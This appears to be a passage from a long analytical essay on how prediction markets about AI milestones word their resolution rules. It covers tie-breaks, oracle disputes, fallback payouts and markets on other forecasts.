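Rank can affect second place, however. Suppose company A leads with a range that starts at 1495, company B scores 1490 ± 3, and company C scores 1488 ± 9. B's range ends at 1493, below A's, so B ranks second. C's range reaches 1497, overlapping A's, so C ties for first on rank and takes second place overall, despite scoring lower than B. C benefits from having a less certain score, usually because it has fewer votes. Polymarket's *Second-best AI Lab end of October?*, which opened on 12 August 2026, could produce this result if its "Lab Rank" column allows for error in the same way.

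That market also has the newest version of the rules. They rank labs instead of individual models, and they exclude models marked "AutoEval", presumably ones that Arena has scored automatically instead of by users' votes. Alphabetical order is still the final tiebreaker. xAI is now listed as SpaceXAI, which moves it ahead of StepFun, Tencent and Thinky, so a company could win or lose a tie because of a rebranding.

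#### Changing the rules of an open market

Polymarket seems to have applied the new tie-break to a market that was already open. *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2025) opened on 10 October 2025, when the series still used scores and alphabetical order, but a copy of the page from mid-May 2026 has the rank rules. By about 20 May, 7,380 people had traded in the market, according to Polymarket's page. Accrue's page of the same name still has the old rules, even though its higher trading volume ($8.0 million, against $5.9 million in mid-May) suggests that it is the more recent copy.

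The change probably cost Anthropic's backers a little. Anthropic comes first alphabetically among the three companies with a realistic chance in June (the others were Google and OpenAI), so it would have won any tie in rounded scores under the old rules. If its main rival is equally likely to be ahead or behind, and the gap between their unrounded scores is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points, the two scores would round to the same number 5% of the time. Anthropic would be slightly behind in half of those cases, so the old contract was worth about 2.5 cents more than the new one.

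The new rules are better because a fraction of a vote is at least some evidence of quality, unlike a name. But 2.5 cents a contract matters to someone trading thousands of them, so a creator who wants to fix a tie-break should do so in the next market.

#### Other ways to settle a tie

Other sites and other Polymarket series treat ties differently. The same invented leaderboard gives several different results under their rules, if we assume that a tie means equal rank wherever the rules do not mention scores.

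| Market | What happens in a tie | Result for the invented companies |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, October 2025 | Alphabet | Alder wins |
| Polymarket, May 2026 | Unrounded score, then alphabet | Willow wins |
| Good Judgment Open | Score, then number of votes | Alder or Willow, whichever has more votes |
| Manifold, end of 2025 | Joint winners | All three share the win |
| Kalshi's *TOPAI* | A tie does not count | Nobody wins at that check |
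| Polymarket, first place by 31 December 2026 | A tie is enough | All three resolve YES |

In a market that pays on individual models, two versions of the same model can also tie. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* reprints rules that break these ties by alphabetical order of the full model name, including suffixes such as "-thinking", so a model without the suffix would beat an otherwise identically named one.

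### First place at noon or at any time

Each monthly market resolves on a single check of the leaderboard, but in the last market in the table, a company qualifies if it reaches first place at any time before the deadline. Polymarket opened that market on 30 April 2026 with a separate yes-or-no contract for each company. If Google led for one week in August but was no longer first on 31 December, its contract would resolve YES, although it would resolve NO in a market based only on the 31 December ranking.

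Several companies can succeed in this series, so the prices do not need to add up to 100%. In mid-May, Google stood at 77%, OpenAI at 41% and xAI at 21%, and the prices of all 14 companies added up to 250%. Many of the smaller prices mean little because there was so little trading. Alibaba stood at 9% although nobody had traded its contract, and trading across the whole market totaled only $14,247.

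The move from score to rank matters much more here than in the monthly series. The 2025 version, Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, required a company to have or tie for the highest score. Maple, 7 points behind the displayed leaders, would have failed that test, but it passes in 2026 because it ties on rank. A newly released model has few votes and therefore a wide range. It might tie for first in its opening days and drop to fifth once more votes arrive, but its company's contract would still resolve YES.

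A brief lead, such as one lasting an hour overnight, is also harder to prove than a result at a scheduled check. The creator should therefore name an archive of the leaderboard or say what evidence of a past ranking is enough.

### Missing companies and missing pages

Kalshi's LiveBench market has contracts for nine companies. If any other company leads, all nine pay nothing, 商傳媒 reports. This was a real possibility in August 2026, when Abacus.AI, which had no contract, had a model in fifth place. The expert panel put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. If that is right, the nine contracts are worth 90.5 cents together, and someone who buys one of each for 95 cents should expect to lose money.

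Polymarket reduces this risk with spare contracts under names such as "Company A", which it can assign to new competitors. In the April 2026 market, for example, it assigned "Company A" to Meta. A contract for "any other company" covers companies without their own contract.

Polymarket's rules also leave some doubt about who owns the Abacus model, which Abacus made by fine-tuning, or further training, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Polymarket pays out on the company that "owns" the top model. Here that probably means Abacus, but a sentence in the rules about fine-tuned models would make this clear.

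The leaderboard might also be offline at the check time. Polymarket's monthly rules keep the market open until the page returns and then use the first check. This moves the deadline, so a model released during the outage could win. If the page never returns, the outcome depends on the market. The October 2025 rules refer to "another resolution source" without naming one. The market on the second-best lab resolves to "Other", but none of its 21 listed outcomes has that name, so every listed company would presumably lose. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* resolves NO.

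A permanent outage looks unlikely. The company behind Arena had reached $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluations by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). A growing business is much more likely to redesign its website than to abandon it, and within a year of October 2025 the site had changed its name, its address and some of its column headings. The August 2026 rules cover such changes better than the older ones because they let Polymarket use each lab's best model if the lab ranking is unavailable or ambiguous.

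### Limits on the AI system

A benchmark score depends on the system that produced it and the conditions of the test. The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark consists of visual puzzles, most of which people can solve in a few minutes. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score &gt;=50% in 2025?* concerned the submission that won the benchmark's $75,000 Top Score Prize. One trader first read the question more broadly and noticed that the best commercial models might score much higher than the prize winner. The traders concluded that entries had to be open-source and could use only about $50 of computing power. The market resolved NO on 5 December 2025, and someone then asked whether it might reopen for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

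GPT-5.2's score was irrelevant, however high. The market measured what a small, cheap, open system could do, which is reasonable to forecast but different from whether AI could solve half the puzzles. The title included "prize winning", but traders had to look up the contest rules to learn what that implied. It would have helped if the market's description had listed the contest's limits and stated what would happen if the organizers changed them.

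#### Release, ownership and cost

*What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a long list of predictions on Manifold, includes several short definitions that other creators could borrow. It counts a product from the company SSI as released only if the product is generally available, without a waitlist. An "open source model" is one whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are public. The company Thinking Machines has to train its own model from scratch, so fine-tuning someone else's does not count. For a question about whether a Chinese model is the best at coding, cost and speed matter only if they make the model difficult to use.

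Even "available" needs a careful definition. One item on the list was about whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would remain free. The list's creator thought it was free because it appeared in their account, then realized they had a paid subscription. GPT-4o had not been free since August 2025, so the item resolved NO. A trader argued that the item should have been cancelled because a model that wasn't free at the start of the year could not "remain" free. Naming the subscription level and stating whether GPT-4o was free at the start of the year would have prevented the argument.

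Requirements for open release can exclude the systems that people most want to know about. The IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, required the system to be open-source before the first day of the contest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who was forecasting the result, called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle". His objection is fair if the market is about whether the capability exists, because a company might keep such a system secret. But publication before the contest is the easiest way to prove that nobody altered the system after seeing the problems, so a market creator who drops the requirement needs another safeguard.

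#### The date by which the system must exist

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between Yudkowsky and another researcher, Paul Christiano. In February 2022, Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano's forecast referred to "an AI built before the IMO". The market would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

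In early 2025, traders argued over whether a new OpenAI model, o3-mini, could settle the market with its score on the 2024 contest problems. AdamK thought a gold-medal score should count if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the problems. The original forecasts covered the 2024 contest, and Yudkowsky had written about the capability existing by the end of 2025. Eric Neyman disagreed because o3-mini did not exist when the 2024 contest took place. He argued that the market should clearly resolve NO if o3-mini earned gold on the 2024 problems but no AI did so on the 2025 problems.

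Christiano sided with Neyman and said he would judge only on the 2025 contest. This was the better reading of the clause, which is useful because a model finished before a contest cannot have been trained on its problems and solutions. If a model is trained afterward, outsiders have to trust the developer's assurance that the training data did not include them.

However, AdamK's rule would have given a faster answer, and it still tests whether an AI can solve problems that are new to it. Either rule works if the market states it in advance. The problem was that "by the end of 2025" in the title looked like a deadline for the capability, while the clause in the description set a much earlier deadline for building the system.

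One trader pointed out that a company could build a winning AI before the July 2025 contest and announce it months later. That would still count if Christiano and Yudkowsky were satisfied about the training data. A market's creator should therefore give separate deadlines for building the system, running the test and publishing the result.

### Benchmark and mathematics clauses in Manifold's 2026 list

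The same Manifold list has clauses on FrontierMath and on METR's time horizon estimates. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and its hardest group is Tier 4. METR is an organization that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a given success rate.

| Clause | Level in December 2025 | Price in mid-June 2026 |
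|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, at least 80% | 40.7% | 99% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, at least 80% | 18.8% | 98.9% |
| METR time horizon above 20 hours | not stated | 96% |
| AI solves a "Solid Result" in FrontierMath: Open Problems | not applicable | 74% |

None of these had resolved by mid-June, despite prices close to 100%. Earlier that month, the creator had said they planned to resolve all the questions around 1 January 2027, although they had already settled a few items. Someone who bought the first clause at 99 cents on the dollar might therefore wait more than six months for a gain of about 1%.

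The FrontierMath market resolves only on the top score on a named leaderboard. A company's own announcement of 85% doesn't count until the score appears there, so the leaderboard requirement also settles who has to run the test. The rule places no restrictions on cost or public release, so any system the leaderboard accepts can qualify, which makes the rule much broader than the ARC-AGI-2 market's.

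The METR clause specifies a 50% success rate, which is essential because METR also publishes horizons at 80%. A model that completes half of 20-hour tasks will reach 80% only on shorter ones, so it could pass at one rate and fail at the other. The clause is less clear about revisions. If METR changed its set of tasks and lowered an estimate from 21 hours to 18, traders could disagree about whether the horizon had ever exceeded 20. The clause could settle this by stating whether the first or the latest published estimate counts.

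The Millennium Prize clause is the loosest of the group. It requires that someone solve an open Millennium Prize problem with "some AI assistance", and it does not mention an award, a journal or the Clay Institute. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis easily meets this description, so the clause should resolve YES without waiting for the award that Kalshi's contract requires. The Manifold creator has promised to use their "best judgement" where a clause is ambiguous. The only real ambiguity here is how widely mathematicians must accept a proof before the problem counts as solved.

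## Deciding who rules on the outcome

Different people make these judgements on each of the four main sites, so a trader has to forecast both the event and how those people will read the rules.

### How each site reaches a ruling

According to *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, a Kalshi staff member decides whether the resolution criteria have been met. This is clerical work for a leaderboard contract like *TOPAI*, but for the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI, it could mean deciding whether a podcast remark counts as an announcement. The law firm Steptoe describes a clause that lets Kalshi settle a contract at its sole discretion when the rules don't address an ambiguity.

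Polymarket's contracts are programs on a blockchain, and a program of this kind can't look up who won a prize. It needs an oracle, a system that supplies it with facts from outside. For most markets, Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA, which works in these steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market resolves as proposed, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
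3. A dispute resets the process. The oracle opens a new request, and someone proposes an outcome again.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the question goes to people who hold UMA's token, a cryptocurrency. They debate the evidence on Discord for 24 to 48 hours, then vote for about 48 hours.

An undisputed market resolves about two hours after someone proposes an outcome, and a disputed one takes four to six days. A proposer who is wrong or proposes too early loses the whole bond.

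UMA's voters stake their own tokens, and those on the losing side forfeit some to the winners, so each voter wants to vote with the majority. *Mantic Monday* explains that this usually produces honest rulings because the correct answer is the natural one to converge on when everyone is guessing how everyone else will vote. The token would also lose value if people stopped trusting the oracle.

On Manifold, the question's creator resolves the market but can pass the decision on to others. The creator of *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* planned to copy the resolution of the Yudkowsky and Christiano market if the winning AI met the new market's extra requirement, and to look for a consensus among users if the situation was more complicated. Metaculus's administrators normally apply a question's criteria themselves, although the question on general AI also allows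 a committee vote. Metaculus has no traders to pay, so a bad ruling distorts forecasters' track records but doesn't cost them money.

### How often people dispute an outcome

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, used blockchain records to reconstruct the history of 185,550 questions that Polymarket had set up by the end of November 2025. That history included 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, about one dispute per hundred proposals. Only 253 of the disputes concerned a replacement request, the stage after which a vote normally follows, so most disputed questions never reached that stage.

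From September to November 2025, the first proposal matched the final outcome in 99.8% to 99.9% of the settled cases that Nechepurenko could compare on Polymarket's newest standard contracts. This does not mean that 99% of the rulings were correct. When nobody disputes a proposal, it automatically becomes the official outcome, whether or not it is true, and a trader with $50 at stake has little reason to risk $750 disputing a false one. A dispute does not show that the proposal was false, either.

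In November 2025, five blockchain addresses made 71% of the proposals on those contracts, and one of them made 45%. Proposing may be even more concentrated than this, since one person can control several addresses. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose, but the version of the oracle behind these contracts can restrict proposals to an approved list, and the records do not show which past requests were restricted this way. Disputes were rarer on these contracts (0.26% of first proposals) than on those using one older version of the oracle (2.6%). More careful proposers or easier questions could explain the difference.

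Polymarket's administrators can also pause a question or resolve it by hand. They seldom did so in this period. The records contain 17 pauses or flags and ten administrative events. The software security firm OpenZeppelin later audited a contract, owned by UMA, that connects Polymarket's newer markets to the oracle. The audit included a reversible pause that can apply to a request before anyone proposes an outcome.

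Clarifications were about as common as disputes. Question creators issued 1,549 clarifications on 1,350 questions, or 0.7% of all questions. Nechepurenko matched each clarification to the oracle requests it concerned. In 83% of these matches, the clarification came after the request was created but before the first proposal. Newer contracts create the request when the market is set up, so most clarifications probably reached people who already held positions. The counts don't show how many clarifications changed a trader's prospects or whether they prevented disputes.

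### The cost of corrupting a vote

A token vote can settle questions that no automatic data feed could, such as whether a remark counted as an announcement, but nobody checks the voters. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, consider this lack of oversight the main weakness of UMA's design. Their example is a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025, which had about $7 million in trading volume and resolved YES although there was no qualifying agreement.

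According to *Mantic Monday*, the oracle ruled in February that an apparent agreement did not count. In March, holders of YES tried again while Polymarket's employees were out of the office, arguing that the February agreement had qualified after all. With two minutes of voting left, an employee stated that Polymarket's view was NO. Voters nearly always follow such statements, but they had no time to switch. Polymarket then changed its view to YES, and the final vote was 99% for YES.

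Voters may also have money on the result. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a May 2026 Wall Street Journal analysis that found some token holders who ruled on disputes held positions in the same markets.

Liu and colleagues propose a way to make a corrupt vote unprofitable. Before each vote, the system estimates the most that anyone could gain from a false ruling, using figures such as the market's open interest. If that gain is G and it takes a share α of the votes to decide the outcome, then voters must commit a total stake of at least

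G / α

before the vote can go ahead. UMA's threshold is 65%, so a market with $650,000 of open interest would need $1 million. Anyone controlling 65% of that stake would have $650,000 to lose, as much as they could hope to gain. Voters may use the same tokens to back several markets, but only up to a limit. Someone with $100,000 could be the sole backer of either of two markets that each need $60,000, but not of both at once.

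After the vote, traders get their money immediately while the winning voters' tokens stay locked. Anyone who thinks the ruling was wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer can't reverse the payout, but can confiscate the tokens of those who voted for a false outcome and use them to compensate traders.

To see whether voters would take part, the researchers simulated the system on 3,029 Polymarket markets that had gone to a UMA vote before June 2026. They used each market's open interest at the time of the challenge and the stakes that UMA's voters held. They set the average cost of checking an outcome at 20 cents, $1 or $4 per voter, which covers a range from an AI-assisted search to about 20 minutes of human work. They ran each market 1,000 times at each cost level and calculated the smallest reward that would attract enough stake. Rewards of about $20, $120 and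 $480, respectively, were enough for 99% of the markets that had enough stake available. Even the highest is below the $750 bond that the loser of a dispute forfeits.

The other 24 markets failed because even all of UMA's available stake would not have been enough. In principle, an attacker could have gained more from each of these markets than the tokens needed to control the vote were worth. Open interest overstates what one attacker could win, since nobody holds every losing contract. But many token holders don't vote, so control would cost less than the calculation assumes.

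The study reports that 3,029 Polymarket markets had gone to a vote by June 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,604 disputes of any kind that Nechepurenko found by the previous November. Growth in trading between those dates may account for some of the gap. Until someone explains the rest, it is safer not to quote an exact share of markets that reach a vote.

More importantly for AI milestones, the model assumes that every market has a correct answer that voters can find and the reviewer gets right. This is reasonable for most disputes. Of 3,323 past UMA votes, 54% ended in a finding that the proposal was too early, 25% in YES, 19% in NO and 2% in "unknown". But confiscating tokens from dishonest voters doesn't help when honest voters disagree about what "announce" means, so Liu and colleagues leave ambiguous markets out of their model.

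### One halftime show, two rulings

Before the Super Bowl in February 2026, traders bet on who would perform at the halftime show. The market drew more than $47.3 million in trading on Kalshi, and a similar one on Polymarket drew over $10 million. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the background of Bad Bunny's show. She danced and mouthed the lyrics, but she had no microphone and did not audibly sing.

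Steptoe reports that Polymarket resolved its contract YES because she had been there live and in person. Kalshi's stricter rulebook excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". Kalshi could have ruled NO on that wording, but it decided that whether she had sung was ambiguous. It invoked its discretion clause, froze trading and paid everyone the last traded price, which was 26 cents per contract for YES holders and 74 cents for NO holders.

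The wording explains only part of the split, because Kalshi's rule pointed toward NO and Kalshi did not apply it in full. A trader who treated the two contracts as the same bet could have lost heavily, for example by buying YES on Kalshi at 26 cents and NO on Polymarket at 70. The pair cost 96 cents and should have paid a dollar whatever happened, but it would have returned only 26 cents.

One Kalshi trader who had backed YES filed a complaint with the CFTC, seeking about $3,700. The CFTC responded to the dispute by stressing that exchanges operate under their own rulebooks, which it does not write. Steptoe advises exchanges to define the key terms, specify which evidence decides the outcome, limit their own discretion and test the rules against awkward cases before trading opens.

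### An AI gold medal that one site counted

The closest AI counterpart is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That July, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, a gold-medal score. The contest's own coordinators had graded the answers by the same criteria they use for students. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved YES for mathematics.

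Polymarket had a $1 million market on whether "any AI gets a gold medal" at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. In its last trades, months after the Gemini result, YES cost 0.1 cents and NO cost 99.9 cents, according to the log on Struct, so traders were almost certain that the market would resolve to NO.

The reason is probably the choice of resolution sources. The rules named the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, which are separate from the Olympiad itself. The market would resolve YES if either source showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. The Grand Challenge required an open-source system, and Gemini is not open source. A NO holder could also argue that medals go to students and that DeepMind had claimed only "gold-medal level performance".

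YES holders had a respectable argument too. Under the rules' opening sentence, the outcome depended only on whether an AI got a gold medal, and the clause about the two sources gave one way to reach YES without ruling out others. People who bought YES to bet on AI's mathematical ability had also been right about that ability.

Polymarket then reused the wording for 2026 with new dates. According to Struct's log, YES traded at 82 cents in June 2026. If the rules are read as they were in 2025, another gold-level score by a private model would not be enough for YES. Buyers must have expected either recognition of a winner by one of the two named sources or a more generous ruling, or perhaps they had not read the rules. So the price doesn't measure the chance that an AI reaches gold-medal standard.

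Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* avoided most of this problem because it didn't require anyone to award a medal, so no outside prize committee could delay the result. The AI needed a score high enough for gold, achieved under the same time limits as the human contestants and reported in reliable publications within a month of the contest.

### When the rules run out

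If the rules don't settle a case, whoever is in charge can clarify them, cancel the market, split the payout or resolve to a percentage.

On Polymarket, a clarification may add context after trading has begun but "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question", and people can disagree about whether one has. One market asked whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy) would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The Defiant (2026) reports that on 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. Two people proposed NO, others disputed both proposals, and the question went to a vote with YES trading at about 12 cents.

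The market resolved NO, and traders sued. One of them lost $500,000 and blamed a change to the rules during trading, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. The trader argued that ordinary readers would think the question was about when the sale happened, not when it was disclosed. Versions of the market with later deadlines had already resolved YES. An AI contract could fail in the same way if a lab reached a milestone on 30 December and announced it on 3 January.

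Clarifying a rule is much fairer before the event than after it. If a market's creator explains beforehand whether a late announcement counts, holders can sell before anyone knows whether the point will matter. If the creator explains it only afterward, the clarification transfers money from one group of traders to another.

Cancellation returns everyone's stake, which is awkward in an active market. Suppose Ana buys a YES contract at 30 cents and sells it to Ben for 80. Repaying Ben in full means taking back Ana's 50-cent profit, which she may already have withdrawn. Cancellation also removes the reward for anyone who forecast well before the ambiguity appeared. It works better on play-money and forecasting sites. Metaculus, for example, can annul a question so that it counts toward nobody's score.

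UMA's voters can choose a 50-50 payout, in which each YES and each NO contract pays 50 cents. The 2% of votes that ended in "unknown" correspond to this outcome. The prospect of a split can distort the price long before anyone votes. If u is the chance of a 50-50 ruling and p is the chance of YES when the rules do give an answer, a YES contract is worth

(1 − u) × p + u / 2

If p is 2% and u is 10%, a YES contract has an expected payout of 6.8 cents, more than three times the 2 cents implied by the event's probability alone. A holder of cheap YES contracts would also profit from persuading voters that the question is unclear.

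Settling at the last traded price, as Kalshi did, avoids the pull toward 50 cents. But after the halftime show, that price reflected guesses about what Kalshi would decide, and Kalshi then used it as the decision. Settling this way also gives anyone able to move the price an unusually strong incentive to do so in the final trades before a freeze.

A market can also resolve to a percentage that somebody chooses. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* would resolve YES if an AI system beat the community prediction before 2026. If that did not happen, and no negative result came out in the last quarter of 2025, the market would resolve to the "subjective credence" of its creator, Jacob Pfau, that it could be done. Pfau would judge whether someone could adapt an AI that already existed, using four months of one engineer's time, to beat the community's Brier score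 across all of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. The Brier score averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome.

The fallback prevents a NO that only means nobody checked, but it also changes what the price measures. Suppose traders see a 10% chance of a demonstrated win, a 20% chance of a clear negative result (which would presumably mean NO) and a 70% chance that Pfau has to choose. If they expect his credence to be 60%, YES is worth 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 52 cents, and 42 of those cents depend on a forecast of Pfau's opinion.

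Pfau took some care over this. He promised not to trade, and later said he regretted it. He answered a trader's question about whether fine-tuning was allowed, and he proposed the detailed wording in the comments, allowing a week for objections. An earlier idea, that the AI should do better "on average for at least 50% of the questions", confused a trader, and Pfau agreed to come back to it. All of this happened while people held positions, but in public and with notice.

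The same trader gets very different results depending on the fallback. The table shows the results for someone who bought 100 YES contracts at 30 cents each, for $30 in total.

| Fallback | Each YES pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 30¢ (refund) | $0 |
| 50-50 payout | 50¢ | $20 profit |
| Last traded price, if 26¢ | 26¢ | $4 loss |
| Creator's credence, if 80% | 80¢ | $50 profit |

A market's rules should therefore specify the fallback in advance. For a milestone that may well happen without anyone testing it, resolving to a percentage set by a named person who does not trade is probably best. When people know the facts but disagree about what a word means, a refund is fairer, if the site can issue one.

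### The wording or the purpose

Many disputes are about whether the judge should apply the rules as written or follow the question's evident purpose. Polymarket tells traders that the rules, not the title, determine how a market resolves.

The case for reading a market's rules literally is that traders paid for a contract with specific wording. People can predict a literal ruling without knowing the judge, and a judge who has to follow the text has less room to favor one side, which matters when those voting on the outcome may hold positions in the market. *Mantic Monday* describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, which would resolve once a major news source published a figure. The New York Times published one within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first. Traders who had bet on the correct number were unhappy,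 but the rule had no provision for revisions, and anyone could have noticed that beforehand.

Reading the rules literally works badly when the resolution source is wrong. Another Polymarket contract relied on the Institute for the Study of War's maps to decide whether Russia had captured the town of Myrnohrad. A few hours before resolution, the map changed to show a capture that had not happened, and the market resolved YES. The institute later called the edit "unapproved". The ruling seems to have benefited only the people who had bought YES cheaply. A price is also less useful to the public if the contract can pay out on a technicality.

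People also disagree about a question's purpose. In January 2026 US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the US government announced that it would "run the country". Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and the market resolved NO. Some traders surely thought the question was about any attack with troops on the ground, and others thought it was about occupation. Without the definition, a judge would have had to choose between those two purposes.

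For this reason, literal reading is the better default, provided that the judge can reject a source that is plainly wrong and uses the contract's purpose to choose between meanings the text allows. By this rule, the Myrnohrad market should have resolved NO. The 2025 Olympiad contract is still a close call. Its text allows both readings, so the judge would turn to its purpose, which favors YES.

Rule writers can reduce the conflict by writing the market's purpose into the rules. In June 2026 Polymarket had markets on when Anthropic would release "Claude Mythos". One set of rules, reprinted by Struct, counted any model with "Mythos" in its official name and any that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class". On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which later Polymarket rules on Struct (2026) describe as "also known as" Claude Mythos. The market on a release by 9 June resolved through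 UMA, with YES at 100% on 13 June, according to Orrery (2026). Rules based only on the product's name would have left traders much more room to dispute the outcome.

Polymarket's contract on the release of "Claude 5" by 12 June was less carefully worded. According to Struct, it accepted a product "explicitly named Claude 5" or one "recognized as a successor to Claude 4". Claude Fable 5 has "Claude" and "5" in its name, but not next to each other, and the second test does not specify who must recognize the product as a successor. If the contract had named Anthropic there, as the Mythos rules did, voters could have checked whether Anthropic had done so.

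## Writing a market on another market's forecast

*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) is a Metaculus question in which a machine has to compete against three graduate students, in physics, mathematics and computer science, on two hours of exam questions designed to favor the students. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* uses the same criteria. The Metaculus question might not resolve until 2040, more than twenty years after it was posted, but a second-order market on how its forecast moves can pay out within weeks.

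Such a market also records changes of opinion. Forecasts should already allow for the progress people expect, so a sudden jump suggests something surprised them. Tamay's *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* used this idea to test whether AI progress will come in large leaps, which could put one developer far ahead of the rest.

### Four markets and their wording

According to the copy in Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?*, Tamay's question resolves YES if the odds of human-machine parity triple "in both the Metaculus prediction and community prediction within a 2-month period". The Metaculus Prediction was a separate forecast that gave more weight to users with better records.

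If p is the probability, the odds are p / (1 − p). Tripling the odds takes a forecast from 50% to 75%, or from 90% to 96.4%. Odds are a sensible unit because, wherever the forecast starts, they triple when forecasters see evidence that is three times as likely if parity is coming as if it is not. A rise of five percentage points takes much stronger evidence at 90% than at 50%.

An item on Manifold's list of AI predictions for 2026 reads "Metaculus will predict AGI before 2030". It resolves YES if "at some point in 2026, this market has an estimate before 2030", where "this market" links to a Metaculus question. The estimate is a median date, which was May 2033 on 24 December 2025. The item will therefore resolve YES if the community prediction gives at least a 50% chance of AGI before 2030 at any moment in 2026. Traders will know the outcome by the start of 2027, perhaps years before the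 Metaculus question resolves.

The reference can also be a survey. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) resolves YES if the median probability experts give such outcomes in "the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI" is above 5%, the median in 2022.

A fourth market depends on how its reference question resolves, not on what that question forecasts. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, another Manifold market, stays open until the Metaculus question on general AI resolves. The creator will then look at the system that met the criteria and resolve the market YES if it would be "absurd to call it AGI", or NO if the creator feels comfortable calling it AGI. One guide is whether anything besides scale and resources would stop the system from running a company or developing new medicines. If the creator can't decide, the market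 may resolve to a percentage, probably the average view of a few AI safety researchers whom the creator likes.

None of these markets depends on a Kalshi or Polymarket price. A market that did would raise the same drafting problems, and its rules would also have to specify whether to use the midpoint or the last trade price.

### Naming the reference and the number

The words "Metaculus" and "AGI" are not enough to identify a single forecast. If the 2026 item had linked to Anthony's easier question, on weakly general AI, it would probably have succeeded on 1 January, because that question's estimate in late 2025 was a date in 2027. The link and the quoted estimate of May 2033 show that the creator meant the harder question. Quoting the current estimate is an easy way to let traders check that they are looking at the right page.

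The word "next" caused more trouble in the survey market. Its creator knew of surveys in 2016 and 2022 and guessed that another might come in 2028. But the organizers had also run one in 2023, with 2,778 respondents and a median of exactly 5%. If that survey counted, the answer was NO. One trader bet on NO at 80%, partly for this reason, and traders later placed more NO bets at 56% to 60%. In March 2026, six days before the market was due to close, the creator said that the 2024 survey would decide it and extended the deadline to wait for the results. The question could have avoided this confusion by naming the survey year or by specifying the first survey with answers collected after a given date.

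The writer also has to specify the survey question and the statistic. According to a comment on the Manifold page, a differently worded question in the same surveys, about humans losing control of AI, had a median of 10%. This market quotes the question it uses, which should rule that figure out. The median is an awkward choice with a threshold of 5%, because people asked for a small probability often write a round number such as 5%. Opinion can therefore shift a good deal without changing the median. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer fell from about 14% to 9% while the median stayed at 5%.

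The gap between median and mean can be even wider on Metaculus. According to Anthony's page, the parity question had a median of 97.5% and a mean of 83.2% in October 2024. For the odds to triple, the median would have to reach 99.2%, but the mean only 93.7%.

Rounding matters this close to 100%. The same page displayed the median as 98% in one place and 97.5% in another. By November 2025 the figure was 96%. Suppose the displayed figure then rose to 99%. The odds would have more than tripled if the unrounded figures were 95.5% and 98.5%, but would have risen only about 2.5-fold if they were 96.4% and 98.5%. The rule should specify how many decimal places count and where to find them.

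Under Tamay's wording, a recovery can also count as a surprise. If the forecast fell from 97.5% to 92.8% after a bad week for AI and then returned to 97.5% within two months, the odds would have tripled, although forecasters would be no more confident than before the fall. Requiring the odds to triple from their highest level in, say, the previous year would exclude this case.

Finally, the writer should state a time zone. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, dates in its questions use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) unless the text specifies otherwise, while the updates to Manifold's 2026 list use Pacific time. The item doesn't specify either one. If the AGI estimate first slipped into 2029 at 5 PM Pacific time on 31 December 2026, it would already be 1 AM on 1 January 2027 in UTC.

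### When the reference changes or ends

The 2026 item has no instructions for what to do if its reference question resolves, changes, closes or disappears, so the creator would have to use their "best judgement" in each case.

**The reference resolves.** Suppose Metaculus decides in October 2026 that a system has passed all four tests, and resolves the question to a date in August. The page then shows a date before 2030, but that date is a result, not an estimate. If the decision came as a surprise, the community prediction might never have dropped below 2030. YES is clearly the fairer ruling, since Metaculus would have confirmed that AGI arrived before 2030, which goes further than predicting it. The rules could say so in one sentence, and should also say whether the first resolution is final, because Metaculus sometimes corrects a resolution later.

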